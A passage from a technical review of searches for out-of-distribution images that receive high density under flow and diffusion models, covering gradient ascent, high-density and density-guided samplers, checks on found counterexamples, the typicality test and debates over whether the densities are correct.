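The table lists the six searches, each with one example result from a set of 20. Log-densities come from the accurate solver and are in nats per dimension, with pixels scaled to between -1 and 1. Each limit applies to every coordinate separately.

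| Search | Quantity maximised | Start | Limit | Log-density | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Test photograph | – | 2.33 | 0.802 |
| Unrestricted | log p(x) | Uniform grey | Valid pixels | 3.72 | 0.603 |
| Random region | log p(x) | Gaussian noise | 0.16 | 1.27 | 0.831 |
| Prior term only | log p_T(x_T) | Gaussian noise | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.858 |
| Near a photograph | log p(x) | Test photograph | 0.06 | 3.49 | 0.783 |
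| Complexity-rewarding | log p(x) plus high-frequency energy | Test photograph | 0.06 | 2.18 | 0.876 |
| Reverse integration | log p of the decoded image | Latent code of a photograph | 0.16 in latent units | 6.69 | 0.400 |

The unrestricted search found images of nearly one colour that scored above the CIFAR-10 test set. Arvinte and colleagues infer that the density has a strong mode around uniform grey. But every run started at uniform grey, so the result doesn't show that grey is the highest peak. Flat images they built by hand also scored higher than the example in the table. That example's PNG file is three-quarters the size of the photograph's. PNG files grow with faint, unpredictable variation as well as with visible detail, so file size is only a rough guide to how complex an image looks.

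Searches near a photograph raised the score by smoothing the picture. In the example, the log-density rose by 1.16 nats per dimension, or about 3,560 nats in total, while the file shrank by only 2 per cent.

The random-region searches made progress, but none reached the average score of the test images. If the starting noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, no model can average more than 0.19 nats per dimension on it because of its entropy, and the example ended at 1.27. The counting argument that explained the failed noise search on Glow does not explain this failure. For this noise and this limit, it rules out only scores better than about 1.4 bits per dimension (2.5 bits if 0.2 is the variance), and the photograph scored 3.6. Images that score as well as photographs may therefore be within reach, and the search may have missed them because some of its runs were unstable.

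The prior-only search ignores the divergence integral, but the integral still rose quickly in the first steps of the run the paper plots. That run ended with a higher total log-density than the full objective reached. In the table's example, however, the prior-only result is 0.35 nats lower.

### Searching through the latent code

Reverse integration starts from the latent code of a photograph, changes the code, and decodes it by running the probability flow equation from noise back to an image. Without step-size tuning, it produced images that scored higher than those from the unrestricted search. Most were smooth patterns of nearly one colour, but some kept part of the original photograph's structure, and in one case a vehicle turned into the silhouette of a cat.

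The Gaussian term rises by only 0.12 nats per dimension when every coordinate of a typical code moves as far towards zero as the limit of 0.16 allows. The example scored 4.36 nats above the test photograph, so nearly all of the difference must come from the divergence integral.

The reverse-integration example scores -2.65 bits per dimension. Its peak can therefore be at most about a sixth of a pixel level wide per coordinate on average, so rounding the image could lower its score considerably.

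### Rewarding complexity

The high-frequency term in the complexity-rewarding search rewards only waves that vary rapidly both across and down the image, so it does not reward fine vertical stripes, for example. The next table shows the results for one photograph of a cat as the term's weight λ increases.

| λ | Log-density (nats per dimension) | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.10 | 0.794 |
| 0.3 | 2.49 | 0.837 |
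| 1 | 2.64 | 0.853 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 0.857 |

From the first row to the last, the log-density falls by 1.14 nats while the complexity rises by 0.063. The last step adds the least complexity per nat lost, with a gain of 0.004 for a drop of 0.68 nats. At λ = 0.3, the added high-frequency pattern lay mostly around the cat, so the search did not simply add noise everywhere.

Arvinte and colleagues report that this search failed to raise the log-density for most photographs, and that none of the six searches found an image with both a high score and high complexity. The paper gives no numerical threshold for either, so the claim is hard to test. The image found with λ = 1 has a log-density of 2.64 and a complexity of 0.853, both higher than those of the test photograph in the first table (2.33 and 0.802). It would be a counterexample if the thresholds were that photograph's values, but might not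 be if they were at the top of the range for test images.

### What the robustness claim covers

Arvinte and colleagues conclude that the density estimate is robust against searches for complex images with high scores. However, the unrestricted and reverse-integration searches both found nearly single-coloured images that score above ordinary photographs, so the density alone would be poor at filtering out pictures that show no animal or vehicle.

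The paper proposes correcting the density for complexity, following Serrà and colleagues, to remove the advantage of simple images, and suggests that the corrected estimate would be safe to use for OOD detection. It describes no search on the corrected score, and its own examples cast doubt on the proposal. One version of the correction adds the compressed size in bits to the log-density in bits. Per dimension, this gives the test photograph −3.64 + 8 × 0.802 = 2.78. The unrestricted example gets 3.19 and the reverse-integration example 5.85, so both still look more normal than the photograph.

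Doubling the weight on file size puts the photograph ahead, but it beats the reverse-integration image by only about 0.1 bits. Rounding that image may widen the gap. A search that maximizes the corrected score might close it by finding images whose density is high for their file size.

### Following the most probable clean image

Karczewski and colleagues took a different route in 2024. Instead of climbing from a finished image, they changed how a diffusion model generates one. At an intermediate time t, generation has produced a noisy image x_t that could have come from many clean images x₀. By Bayes' rule, the log-density of each clean image given the noisy one is

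log p(x₀ | x_t) = log p(x₀) − ‖x_t − α_t x₀‖² / (2σ_t²) + constant

where α_t is the factor by which the noising process has scaled the clean image and σ_t is the standard deviation of the noise. The clean image that maximises this expression is the mode of the denoising distribution.

The search for this mode raises log p(x₀), as gradient ascent on the input would, while the second term penalises distance from the noisy image. This penalty weakens as the noise increases, and near pure noise it does little to stop the search from reaching the highest peak of the density.

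The paper proves that if the mode moves smoothly as the noise level s falls from t to 0, its path y_s starts at x_t and obeys

dy/ds = f(s) y − g(s)² ∇log p_s(y) − ½ g(s)² A⁻¹ ∇Δ log p_s(y)

where f and g describe the noising process and Δ is the sum of the second derivatives. The matrix A holds all the second derivatives of log p_s, minus a multiple of the identity matrix. Solving this equation would lead from a noisy image straight to its most probable clean version.

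The calculation is too large for images. Karczewski and colleagues estimate that each step would take at least 6,000 times as much computation as evaluating the score function once for CIFAR-10 images, and about 400,000 times as much for images of 256 by 256 pixels.

The mode can also jump as the noise falls, and an equation that moves y continuously cannot follow the jump. The paper gives a one-dimensional example with peaks at −2.5 and −1.5, each with a weight of 0.274, and a third at 1 with a weight of 0.45. With enough noise, the two left peaks merge into one that is higher than the right peak, so the mode is at about −1.81. As the noise falls, the two left peaks separate, each is lower than the right peak, and the mode jumps to 0.86.

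### The high-density sampler

The practical method drops the last term of the equation, which is zero if the data are Gaussian:

dy/ds = f(s) y − g(s)² ∇log p_s(y)

This is the random reverse process without its noise. It is also the probability flow equation with g(s)² in place of ½g(s)². The new sampler therefore pushes towards high density twice as hard as the probability flow equation does, without the noise that offsets this stronger push in the reverse process.

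To generate an image, the sampler first runs an ordinary sampling method from pure noise at time T down to a chosen time t. It then solves the equation above from t to 0, and the value of t limits how far the result can move from an ordinary sample.

For example, suppose the data follow a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and the noising process keeps the total variance at one. The sampler then ends at α_t x_t. If α_t = 0.5, it returns a point at half the usual radius of 55.4, where the log-density is 0.375 nats (0.54 bits) per dimension higher than at a typical sample. If α_t is close to zero, it returns a point very close to the origin, which is the mode.

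Real images are not Gaussian, so the sampler is not guaranteed to reach a mode. Karczewski and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 by comparing its output with 512 ordinary clean images generated from the same noisy image. At every noise level they tried, none of the 512 had a higher density, given the noisy image, than the sampler's output.

They then compared samplers across five models. The table gives average bits per dimension, with the switching time t in brackets. Lower values mean a higher density. All scores come from the probability flow equation, and each average is over 1,024 images for CIFAR-10 and 192 for the other data sets.

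| Model | Ordinary samples | Switch at lower noise | Switch at higher noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained for likelihood | 4.17 | 2.65 (0.3T) | 0.24 (0.7T) |
| CIFAR-10, trained for sample quality | 4.55 | 2.74 (0.3T) | 0.46 (0.7T) |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 3.16 | -2.10 (0.0125T) | -2.74 (0.05T) |
| Faces, 256 × 256 | 1.01 | -4.01 (0.3T) | -2.58 (0.5T) |
| Churches, 256 × 256 | 0.77 | -1.15 (0.3T) | -0.66 (0.5T) |

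For faces, the gap between ordinary samples and the best setting is 5.02 bits per dimension, or nearly a million bits over the whole image. The standard deviations are 0.41 and 0.96 bits per dimension, so ordinary variation between samples does not explain the gap.

On faces and churches, switching at higher noise gave a lower density, although the weaker penalty should allow a higher one. This suggests that the sampler stops well short of the true mode at those settings, and that the model scores some images higher than those the sampler found. The best averages for the three models of larger images are negative, so these images, like the reverse-integration example, sit on density peaks narrower than one pixel level.

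### Cartoons, blurs and blank images

The kind of image depended on how much noise remained at the switch. With little noise, the sampler returned blurred pictures, and with a lot, it returned blank images. With a moderate amount, it returned what look like cartoon drawings, although the training sets contain no cartoons. For faces, the blurred pictures scored highest, but the cartoons still scored well above ordinary samples.

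Stable Diffusion v2.1, a text-to-image model, behaved similarly even when every prompt began with "A photo of". The model runs diffusion on compressed codes instead of pixels, so the effect is not limited to densities over pixels.

Whether a cartoon face counts as OOD depends on criterion A. It fails "a photograph of a face", because a camera would not produce it, but it meets "shows a face". The blank images fail both. Karczewski and colleagues set no criterion in advance because they wanted to see what the high-density regions contain.

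Lu and colleagues found that simple images still score highest when the training set contains only cluttered ones, but they did not report that test for a diffusion model. The cartoons provide some of the missing evidence, but photographs of faces also contain smooth areas and blurred backgrounds, so a model could learn from them that smoothness is likely.

Karczewski and colleagues suggest that cartoons and blurry images have higher density because they have lower local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways an image can vary while remaining plausible. Images with more local detail can vary in more ways, so their probability is spread over more directions and their density is lower.

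A later measurement only partly supports this explanation. *Devil is in the Details* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2025) compared density with PNG size for EDM2, a diffusion model of ImageNet pictures at 512 by 512 pixels. Negative log-density had an 84 per cent correlation with file size, while FLIPD, an existing estimate of local intrinsic dimension, reached only 29 per cent. Either FLIPD measures the dimension poorly or the dimension is only part of the reason. Density correlated best with file size at an intermediate noise level, so the density of a clean image is not the best available measure of its detail.

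### Comparing the sampler with ascent on the input

The high-density sampler takes about as much computation as generating an image, because it uses only the score function that the network already provides. Ascent on the input took Arvinte and colleagues hours per image. The sampler can produce hundreds of high-scoring images in that time, though each image must still be scored accurately afterwards.

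Gradient ascent is better suited than the sampler to testing a precise claim, because it can start from any image, stay within a specified set of images, and include a term that rewards complexity or distance from the training data. The sampler has no such term, starts from the model's own noisy samples, and tends towards smooth images, so it could not have tested whether complex images score highly.

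Both methods can stop below the highest density. Ascent can end at a local peak or fall short because of a poor step size, and the sampler follows an equation that is exact only for Gaussian data. A tester can combine them by starting ascent from the sampler's output. Since Bayes' rule applies to any noisy image, a tester could also add noise to a picture of a house number and start the sampler there, to keep the search near a chosen OOD image.

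Searches through the generation process did better than the search over pixels on CIFAR-10. The unrestricted pixel search by Arvinte and colleagues reached 1.63 bits per dimension in their example, compared with −2.65 for reverse integration and averages of 0.24 and 0.46 for the sampler at its highest noise setting. The comparison is rough because the models differ and two figures come from single images. Still, the advantage is plausible because a small change early in generation can smooth a whole image at once, while ascent on pixels must coordinate thousands of separate changes.

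### Shrinking the latent code

The 2025 paper lists three limits of the high-density sampler. The sampler applies only to noising processes with linear drift, relies on an approximation, and targets only the highest densities, where images look unrealistic. The paper also examines a simpler method, which multiplies the latent code by a factor β below one and decodes the result. Earlier researchers had seen that this removes detail while keeping the subject of the picture.

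Shrinking the code raises the density of the latent vector, but this does not have to raise the density of the decoded image. To check whether it does, one takes the direction in which the latent density rises fastest, carries it through the decoder, and tests whether the image density rises in the resulting direction:

∇log p₀(x₀)ᵀ (∂x₀/∂x_T) ∇log p_T(x_T) ≥ 0

Karczewski and colleagues call this condition score alignment. It held for 97 per cent of random latent codes in a CIFAR-10 model and for all those tested in EDM2. The paper also constructs a case in which alignment fails, so whether it holds depends on the model and the latent code.

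The result gives a quick test for a search that doesn't need the gradient of the log-density. The tester decodes βx_T for several values of β between 1 and 0 and scores each image with an accurate solver. The 97 per cent figure applies only to codes of ordinary length, and shrinking a code moves it away from the region where the condition was tested. The score may therefore stop rising as β shrinks, so the tester should keep the highest-scoring image rather than assume that the smallest β is best.

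### Aiming for a chosen density

The same paper introduces density guidance, which steers generation towards a chosen quantile q of the log-density. It multiplies the score function in the probability flow equation by

η = 1 + √(2D) · Φ⁻¹(q) / ‖σ_t ∇log p_t(x)‖²

where D is the number of coordinates and Φ⁻¹(q) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a Gaussian reaches quantile q. A value of η = 1 gives the ordinary sampler.

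This formula also shows how extreme the high-density sampler is. When noise dominates the image, the squared norm in the denominator is close to D. With 3,072 coordinates, aiming for the 99th percentile then gives η = 1.06, so the push towards high density is only 6 per cent stronger than usual. The high-density sampler corresponds to η = 2, which the formula gives only for a target 39 standard deviations above the mean. This is the same distance as between the origin and typical samples in the Gaussian example at the start.

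Images made with moderate guidance remain realistic, and higher densities give smoother pictures with less texture. Guidance therefore does not find OOD images by itself, but it could help against detectors that also reject overly high scores, such as the typicality test, which would reject the cartoons and blank images. Guidance can keep the density within the accepted range while a separate term moves the content away from the training data.

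The accepted range may also have to differ by class. In EDM2, which generates images of a requested class, the log-densities for "fox" and "whistle" had clearly different distributions. An ordinary image from one class could therefore score higher than most images from another, so a tester should set the threshold from held-out images of the class the model was asked to score.

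## Checking whether a found point is a genuine counterexample

An input with a high score needs five checks. Three can disqualify it as a counterexample: rescoring it, rounding its pixels and judging its content. The other two, scoring it under other models and measuring the width of the score peak around it, only help to explain the high score.

### Rescoring the input

The tester starts by rescoring the input with the accurate estimator that set the threshold. If the score drops below the threshold, the high score came from an error in the search's calculation, and the input is not evidence against the model. Repeating the calculation in double precision also exposes any errors caused by limited numerical precision.

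### Rounding to whole pixel levels

Image files store whole pixel levels, but gradient ascent usually ends at fractional ones. The reverse-integration image that Arvinte and colleagues found has a log-density of 6.69 nats per dimension, which converts to −2.65 bits per dimension. With distances measured in pixel levels, the density is 2^2.65 per coordinate, or about 2^8,100 over all 3,072 coordinates. The inputs that round to the same stored image form a cell with a volume of 1 in these units. If the density stayed this high across the cell, the cell's probability would be about 2^8,100, but a probability cannot exceed 1. The peak must therefore be narrower than the cell in at least some directions.

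A Gaussian peak shows how much rounding can cost. Suppose the peak is equally wide in every coordinate and contains all of the model's probability. To be this high, it must have a standard deviation of about 0.063 levels. Rounding moves each coordinate by up to half a level, with a mean squared movement of 1/12 if the movements are evenly spread. The log-density then falls by

(1/12) / (2 × 0.0635²) ≈ 10.3 nats

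per dimension, or 14.9 bits. The rounded image would take about 12.3 bits per dimension, which is worse than random noise. A real density usually has broader features around such a peak, and these would limit the loss.

An image of exactly one colour is more likely to survive rounding. All its pixels shift by the same amount in each colour channel, so the image changes slightly in brightness or tint but gains no texture. A smooth gradient is more vulnerable because rounding turns it into small steps.

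The rounded image may itself lie on a spike, so the tester should average its log-density over dequantisation noise, as is done for the held-out images. This average cannot correspond to less than zero bits.

If training added such noise to the pixels, the correct density is constant across each cell and equals the probability of the stored image. With pixel values measured in levels, this density never exceeds 1, so the model is wrong at any input where it gives a negative number of bits per dimension. If training used whole levels without noise, the correct density is infinite at the images that can occur and zero between levels, so a high score between levels is also an error.

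An input that fails this check is a counterexample only if the search set allows fractional pixel values. A filter that reads ordinary image files will never receive it, but a filter that reads the output of other software might.

### Confirming that the input is out-of-distribution

The input must also be OOD by criterion A, and the evidence for this must not be a quantity that the search optimised. If the criterion is based on content, the tester can mix the found inputs with held-out images and ask people who do not know which are which to judge them. The share of held-out images they reject indicates how reliable their judgements are. Looking up the nearest training images also helps, because a search can end at a blurred copy of one.

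If the input fails this check, the model has given a high score to an acceptable image. The search may have left the OOD region it started in, or the search's stand-in for criterion A may have been too loose.

A second automatic detector is a poor substitute for human judges. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) tested detectors on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, with the overlapping classes removed from CIFAR-100. Both sets come from the same larger collection, so their textures are similar. Four detectors based on PixelCNN++ had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.61, where guessing would give 0.5. The best detector, which combined a VAE with a test for correlated pixels, reached 0.84.

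A much simpler detector, which uses only linear relations between pixels, separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.95. A detector that flags a found image as abnormal may therefore be responding to the image's texture rather than what it depicts.

### Scoring it under other models

The next check is to retrain the same architecture from different random weights and, if possible, train other model families on the same data. Each model needs its own threshold, set at the same quantile of its held-out scores. If only the original model scores the input highly, the cause is probably specific to its trained weights. If all the flows score it highly but the autoregressive models do not, the cause is more likely the architecture. Either way, the input is a counterexample to a claim about the original model.

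Nalisnick and colleagues found that a Glow model trained on CelebA gave faces and CIFAR images almost the same distribution of scores, while the two distributions overlapped less for PixelCNN and a VAE. They also could not replicate the reported performance of WAIC, the ensemble score.

Models trained on the same data with similar methods can make the same error, so agreement between models does not prove that the true density is high at the input.

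### Measuring the width of the peak

To measure the width, the tester adds Gaussian noise of increasing strength to the input and records how far the average score falls, then does the same with held-out photographs. For a Gaussian peak with standard deviation sᵢ in direction i, noise of standard deviation σ lowers the log-density by an average of

½ σ² Σᵢ 1/sᵢ²

The narrowest directions contribute most of this sum. For example, if half the directions have a standard deviation of 0.1 levels and the rest have 10 levels, noise of 0.1 levels lowers the score by 0.25 nats per dimension, almost entirely because of the narrow half.

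A diffusion model can be used to count the narrow directions. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes an estimator that adds slight noise to the input many times and computes the score function at each noisy copy. Near a thin sheet of high density, these vectors point back towards the sheet, so the number of independent directions among them estimates the number of narrow directions. Subtracting this number from the number of coordinates gives an estimate of the local intrinsic dimension.

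An ordinary input is unlikely to land on a very narrow peak, but an attacker can submit the exact input that the search found. A narrow peak therefore matters more for deliberate attacks than for accidental failures.

### Can a correct density be high at an atypical input?

An input that passes the checks on score, rounding and content refutes the claim that the density is a safe filter. Researchers disagree about whether it also shows that the model has learned the wrong density.

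One side argues that even a perfect model can give its highest scores to inputs it would almost never generate, as a high-dimensional Gaussian does at its centre. Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that this explains the high scores given to images of house numbers. On this view, it is a mistake to treat high density as a sign that an input is typical.

Wang and colleagues showed that this failure does not require a deep network. A Gaussian fitted directly to CIFAR-10 pixels failed in the same way, with an AUROC of 0.02 for SVHN. However, a Gaussian is a crude model of photographs, so its high scores for SVHN's house numbers do not show that the correct density is high there.

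### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the location of the peaks is partly a matter of convention. If an invertible function f gives each input new coordinates, the density becomes

p_new( f(x) ) = p(x) / | det J_f(x) |

where J_f is the matrix of derivatives of f. The density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together. No information is lost, so Le Lan and Dinh argue that a detector with unlimited data should reach the same verdicts in either set of coordinates.

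A change of variables can remove a density's peak entirely. For example, a standard normal variable x has density 0.399 at x = 0 and 0.0044 at x = 3, a ratio of 90. If we replace x with u = Φ(x), where Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the probability of a value below x, the two points become 0.5 and 0.9987. The derivative of Φ is the normal density, so the change-of-variables formula divides the density at each point by itself. The density of u is therefore 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, which makes u uniform.

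The same construction works in many dimensions if we replace each coordinate with its distribution function given the coordinates before it. Every input then has the same log-density, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can reject any of them.

Le Lan and Dinh also prove that changing a single coordinate can produce almost any ranking of inputs by density. Suppose a variable has density 1.8 between 0 and 0.5 and density 0.2 between 0.5 and 1. Stretching the left half by a factor of 9 and compressing the right half by the same factor swaps the two densities. The left half still contains 90 per cent of the probability, but a density threshold between 0.2 and 1.8 now accepts only the right half. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can exchange the densities of a normal input and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

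Their example in ordinary pixel values is a black picture with a few white pixels. The black pixels are spread over 1,000 units of colour space and the white ones over a single unit, so both can have a density of about 0.001. A rare dark grey has a density of 0.0001, so a density threshold rejects the grey pixels, which are hard to see, and accepts the white ones. (The paper gives the share of white pixels as 1001⁻³, but equal densities require 1/1001.)

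*Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives a numerical example in which a change of variables makes density-based detection fail. The effect can also be large for images. In Dauncey and colleagues' colour-coordinate experiment, the shifts in score differed between photographs by more than the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 under Glow.

A ratio of two densities does not depend on the coordinates, since both contain the same factor |det J_f|, which cancels. But choosing the second density amounts to guessing how anomalies are distributed. *On Gradients of Deep Generative Models for Representation-Invariant Anomaly Detection* proposes using the gradient of the log-density instead, on the grounds that it does not depend on the coordinates. This is true of the gradient with respect to the model's weights, because |det J_f| does not depend on them. But the gradient with respect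 to the input, which the search follows, changes with the coordinates.

Which image has the highest density depends on the choice of coordinates as well as the data. But a particular filter uses fixed coordinates, so a counterexample in those coordinates still refutes a claim about that filter.

### The typicality test

If high density does not make an input normal, one remedy is to reject scores that are unusual in either direction. The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues takes a batch of M inputs and computes

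| (average of −log p over the batch) − (average of −log p over the training set) |

The training average estimates the model's entropy, and it detected OOD inputs better than an average over the model's own samples. To set the limit, the test draws many batches of the same size from held-out data, computes the difference for each, and takes the 99th percentile of these differences.

The test worked well on batches. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it rejected 42 per cent of SVHN batches of two images and all SVHN batches of ten, but only 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 batches. It did much worse when the scores of the two datasets overlapped. With PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, it rejected only 1 per cent of batches from NotMNIST (letters in many fonts), even with 25 images per batch. With the Glow model trained on CelebA, the CIFAR images had an average score closer to the training average than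 unseen faces did, so larger batches could not help.

A search produces individual images, so checking them requires a version with M = 1. Wang and colleagues tested one that measures how far an image's score lies from the median score of normal images. The table gives AUROCs for autoregressive models and for the plain Gaussian.

| Normal images | OOD images | Autoregressive, low density | Autoregressive, unusual density | Gaussian, low density | Gaussian, unusual density |
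|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.64 |

Rejecting unusual scores helps greatly with SVHN, but it sometimes does worse than rejecting low scores alone, and 0.69 is still a weak result.

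A single-image typicality test also offers little protection against someone who knows its rule. In the PixelCNN++ results of Serrà and colleagues, flat colours took far fewer bits than photographs, and random noise took far more. Adding noise to a flat colour raises the number of bits, and at some strength it should match the photographs' average of 2.21 bits per dimension. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.1 pixel levels contains about 2.2 bits per dimension, so the noise needs to be no stronger than about that. The test accepts the resulting picture, which is nearly blank, and finding it takes only a few trials of different noise strengths.

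Wang and colleagues looked at the pattern of errors instead of the total score. Their white noise test predicts each pixel value from earlier ones, subtracts the prediction, and checks whether the errors are correlated down the image. For PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the test raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.83 on SVHN and from 0.77 to 0.97 on CelebA. Researchers are still developing goodness-of-fit tests, and *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) applies them to latent spaces.

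### The case for estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reply that the models are wrong. The process that generated CIFAR-10 would never produce an image of a house number, so the correct density for such an image should be zero. A change of coordinates multiplies the density by a finite factor, so a density of zero stays zero. Le Lan and Dinh's construction therefore cannot give an input outside the support (the region where the correct density is positive) a higher density than one inside it.

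The assumption about the support can't be tested, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Le Lan and Dinh object that even slight Gaussian noise in the data makes the density positive everywhere, but a positive density can still be very low. If the noise has a standard deviation of one pixel level and a house-number image differs from every possible photograph by at least 10 levels (root mean square), its correct density would correspond to more than 70 bits per dimension. That is a far lower density than Glow gave house numbers, at 2.389 bits per dimension. Once the density is positive, a change of coordinates could reverse the ranking, but only by stretching space enormously.

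Zhang and colleagues explain how such a large error can go unnoticed. Suppose a million images are equally likely and 100 others are impossible. A model that moves one ten-thousandth of the probability to the impossible images scores each of them slightly above the real ones. Its average log-probability on real images falls by only 0.0001 nats.

This calculation can be done roughly for house numbers using the 2018 Glow figures. The model trained on SVHN used 2.057 bits per dimension for unseen house numbers, so nearly all of them should fall within a set of at most about 2^(2.057 × 3,072) images. The CIFAR-10 model gives a typical house-number image a probability of about 2^(−2.389 × 3,072), so the whole set has a probability of roughly 2^−1,020. Correcting the error would therefore improve the average score on photographs by an amount too small to measure, and samples from the model would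 almost never show a house number. Both sides of the dispute predict that such samples will be absent, so their absence does not settle it.

Zhang and colleagues also trained PixelCNN++ to give low density to chosen OOD images, and this did not worsen its likelihood on in-distribution images. The training data are therefore compatible with low scores for those OOD images. This supports the view that estimation error explains the high scores, but it does not establish the correct density.

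They also call the typical set an arbitrary choice. For 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 75 per cent of the time, the typical set contains sequences with about 75 heads and excludes the most probable sequence, 100 heads. Replacing one typical sequence with 100 heads gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability. The typical set's small size and high total probability alone therefore give no reason to call 100 heads abnormal.

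In their view, the typicality test works because it corrects for a known error. If a model scores some OOD images too highly, rejecting unusually high scores catches them. The test's success is therefore consistent with both explanations. The test can also fail with a perfect model. For a two-dimensional Gaussian, moving every sample onto a diagonal line at its original distance from the centre leaves all the scores unchanged, so no test based only on the score can detect the difference.

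### A geometric explanation

Kamkari and colleagues accept that the correct density on OOD images is close to zero, and use geometry to explain how a good model can still assign them high density. Simple images vary in fewer ways than photographs, so the model can concentrate density in a very small volume around them.

They illustrate this with two Gaussian clusters in three dimensions. The cluster of normal data has standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. The cluster of outliers has σ in one direction and ε in the other two, and contains a small share δ of the probability. The ratio of the peak densities, outliers to normal data, is

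δσ / ( (1 − δ) ε )

With σ = 1, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the outlier peak is about ten times as high as the normal peak, although only 1 per cent of samples come from it. Each further direction in which the outliers are narrow and the normal data wide multiplies this ratio by σ/ε, or 1,000, so the ratio can be far larger for images with thousands of coordinates.

This also explains why the failure runs in one direction. If a model assigned high density to a set of more complex images, that set would occupy a large volume and carry enough probability for such images to appear among the samples. Kamkari and colleagues therefore accept an input as normal only if both its density and its local intrinsic dimension are high. They report that this detector matches or outperforms the best existing methods using the same models. They tested it on collected images, so the results do not show that it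 would withstand a search, which could raise both quantities at once.

### Which faults a find reveals

The table shows how the two sides disagree about what is at fault when they look at the same found input. All four inputs are out-of-distribution by the tester's criterion and have passed the score check.

| High-scoring input | If correct densities can be high at atypical inputs | If the cause is estimation error |
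|---|---|---|
| House number, for a model of animals and vehicles | Using density as a detector | The model |
| Nearly blank picture | Using density as a detector | The model, if the data source never produces such pictures |
| Blurred face, for a model of face photographs | Using density as a detector | Using density as a detector, if the source can produce blurred photographs |
| Spike between whole pixel levels | The model | The model |

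If Le Lan and Dinh are right, the house number, the blank picture and the blurred face score highly because density is used as the score, since even a perfect model's ranking of inputs by density depends on the coordinates. According to the geometric explanation, the high scores of house numbers are the model's error, but the error should cover a region with almost no probability.

If the model assigns the point too high a density, training that lowers the density of OOD inputs may help. If the density is correct, the detector needs a different score, such as a density ratio.

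Nobody knows the true density of real photographs, but researchers can train models on images generated by another model and treat that model's density as the true one. Wang and colleagues did this with a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. They drew 80,000 images from it and trained a PixelCNN++ and an energy-based model on them. To make outliers, they set half of each latent code to zero, which moves the code towards the centre of its Gaussian distribution. The VAE gave these outliers higher densities than its ordinary samples, though it could provide only lower bounds. Both trained models also tended to score the outliers higher, which was correct because the VAE defined the true density. The energy-based model's error was to separate the outliers from ordinary samples much less clearly than the VAE did. Running gradient ascent on models trained this way would show how much of each found point's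 score is justified by the true density.

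## What a search that finds nothing shows

When a search ends without a candidate, either the search set S contains no OOD input that scores above the threshold t, or the search missed one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the resulting asymmetry for classifiers, where an attacker needs only one way past a defence but a defender must show that no attack can succeed. Someone who wants to call a density model a safe filter must likewise show that no OOD input can get past it.

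How much evidence a null result provides depends on the power of the search, which is the probability that it would have found a counterexample if S contained one. Power can be low for several reasons, some of which cannot be detected from the record of the runs.

### A peak that ascent almost never reaches

Consider a density in 100 dimensions that mixes two Gaussians. A standard Gaussian at the origin holds almost all the probability. The other has a weight of one in a billion and a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction, and its centre lies at distance 10 from the origin, about as far out as typical samples of the main Gaussian. The height of its peak above the main peak is

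log(10⁻⁹) + 100 × log(1/0.1) = −20.7 + 230.3 ≈ 209.5 nats

The tiny weight costs 20.7 nats, but the narrowness gains 2.3 nats in each dimension.

At distance r from its centre, the narrow Gaussian's log density is r²/(2 × 0.01) = 50r² nats below its peak. The main Gaussian's log density there is about 50 nats below its own peak. The narrow Gaussian is therefore higher where 50r² is less than about 259.5, or within about 2.3 units of its centre. Beyond that distance, the gradient points towards the origin.

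A start drawn from the main Gaussian lands in this ball with probability below 10^-56, because the ball's volume is about 10^-3.5 and the main Gaussian's density inside it is at most 10^-52.8. Some starts outside the ball also reach the peak, because their straight path to the origin crosses the ball. These starts all lie within about 13 degrees of the peak's direction, and a random direction falls in that cone with probability below 10^-64, so the total probability of reaching the peak is still below 10^-56.

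In practice, every run ends at the origin with the same score. This shows only that all the runs started in the same basin of attraction, not that the origin is a global maximum. More steps would not find a higher score, because the runs have already converged.

A search that starts inside the ball can still miss the peak if the step size is too large, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. With a step size of 0.1, which suits the main Gaussian, each step multiplies the distance from the narrow peak's centre by 9. A point at distance 0.5 moves to distance 4.5, outside the basin, and then climbs to the origin.

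Sampling from the whole model works better here than ascent. On average, one sample in a billion comes from the narrow Gaussian, so a billion samples have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. If the weight were one in a thousand, a few thousand samples would probably include one from the narrow Gaussian, while ascent from the main Gaussian would still miss the peak. Scoring the model's own samples and starting some runs from the best of them can therefore find a kind of peak that other starts miss.

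### Hand-built images that outscored a search

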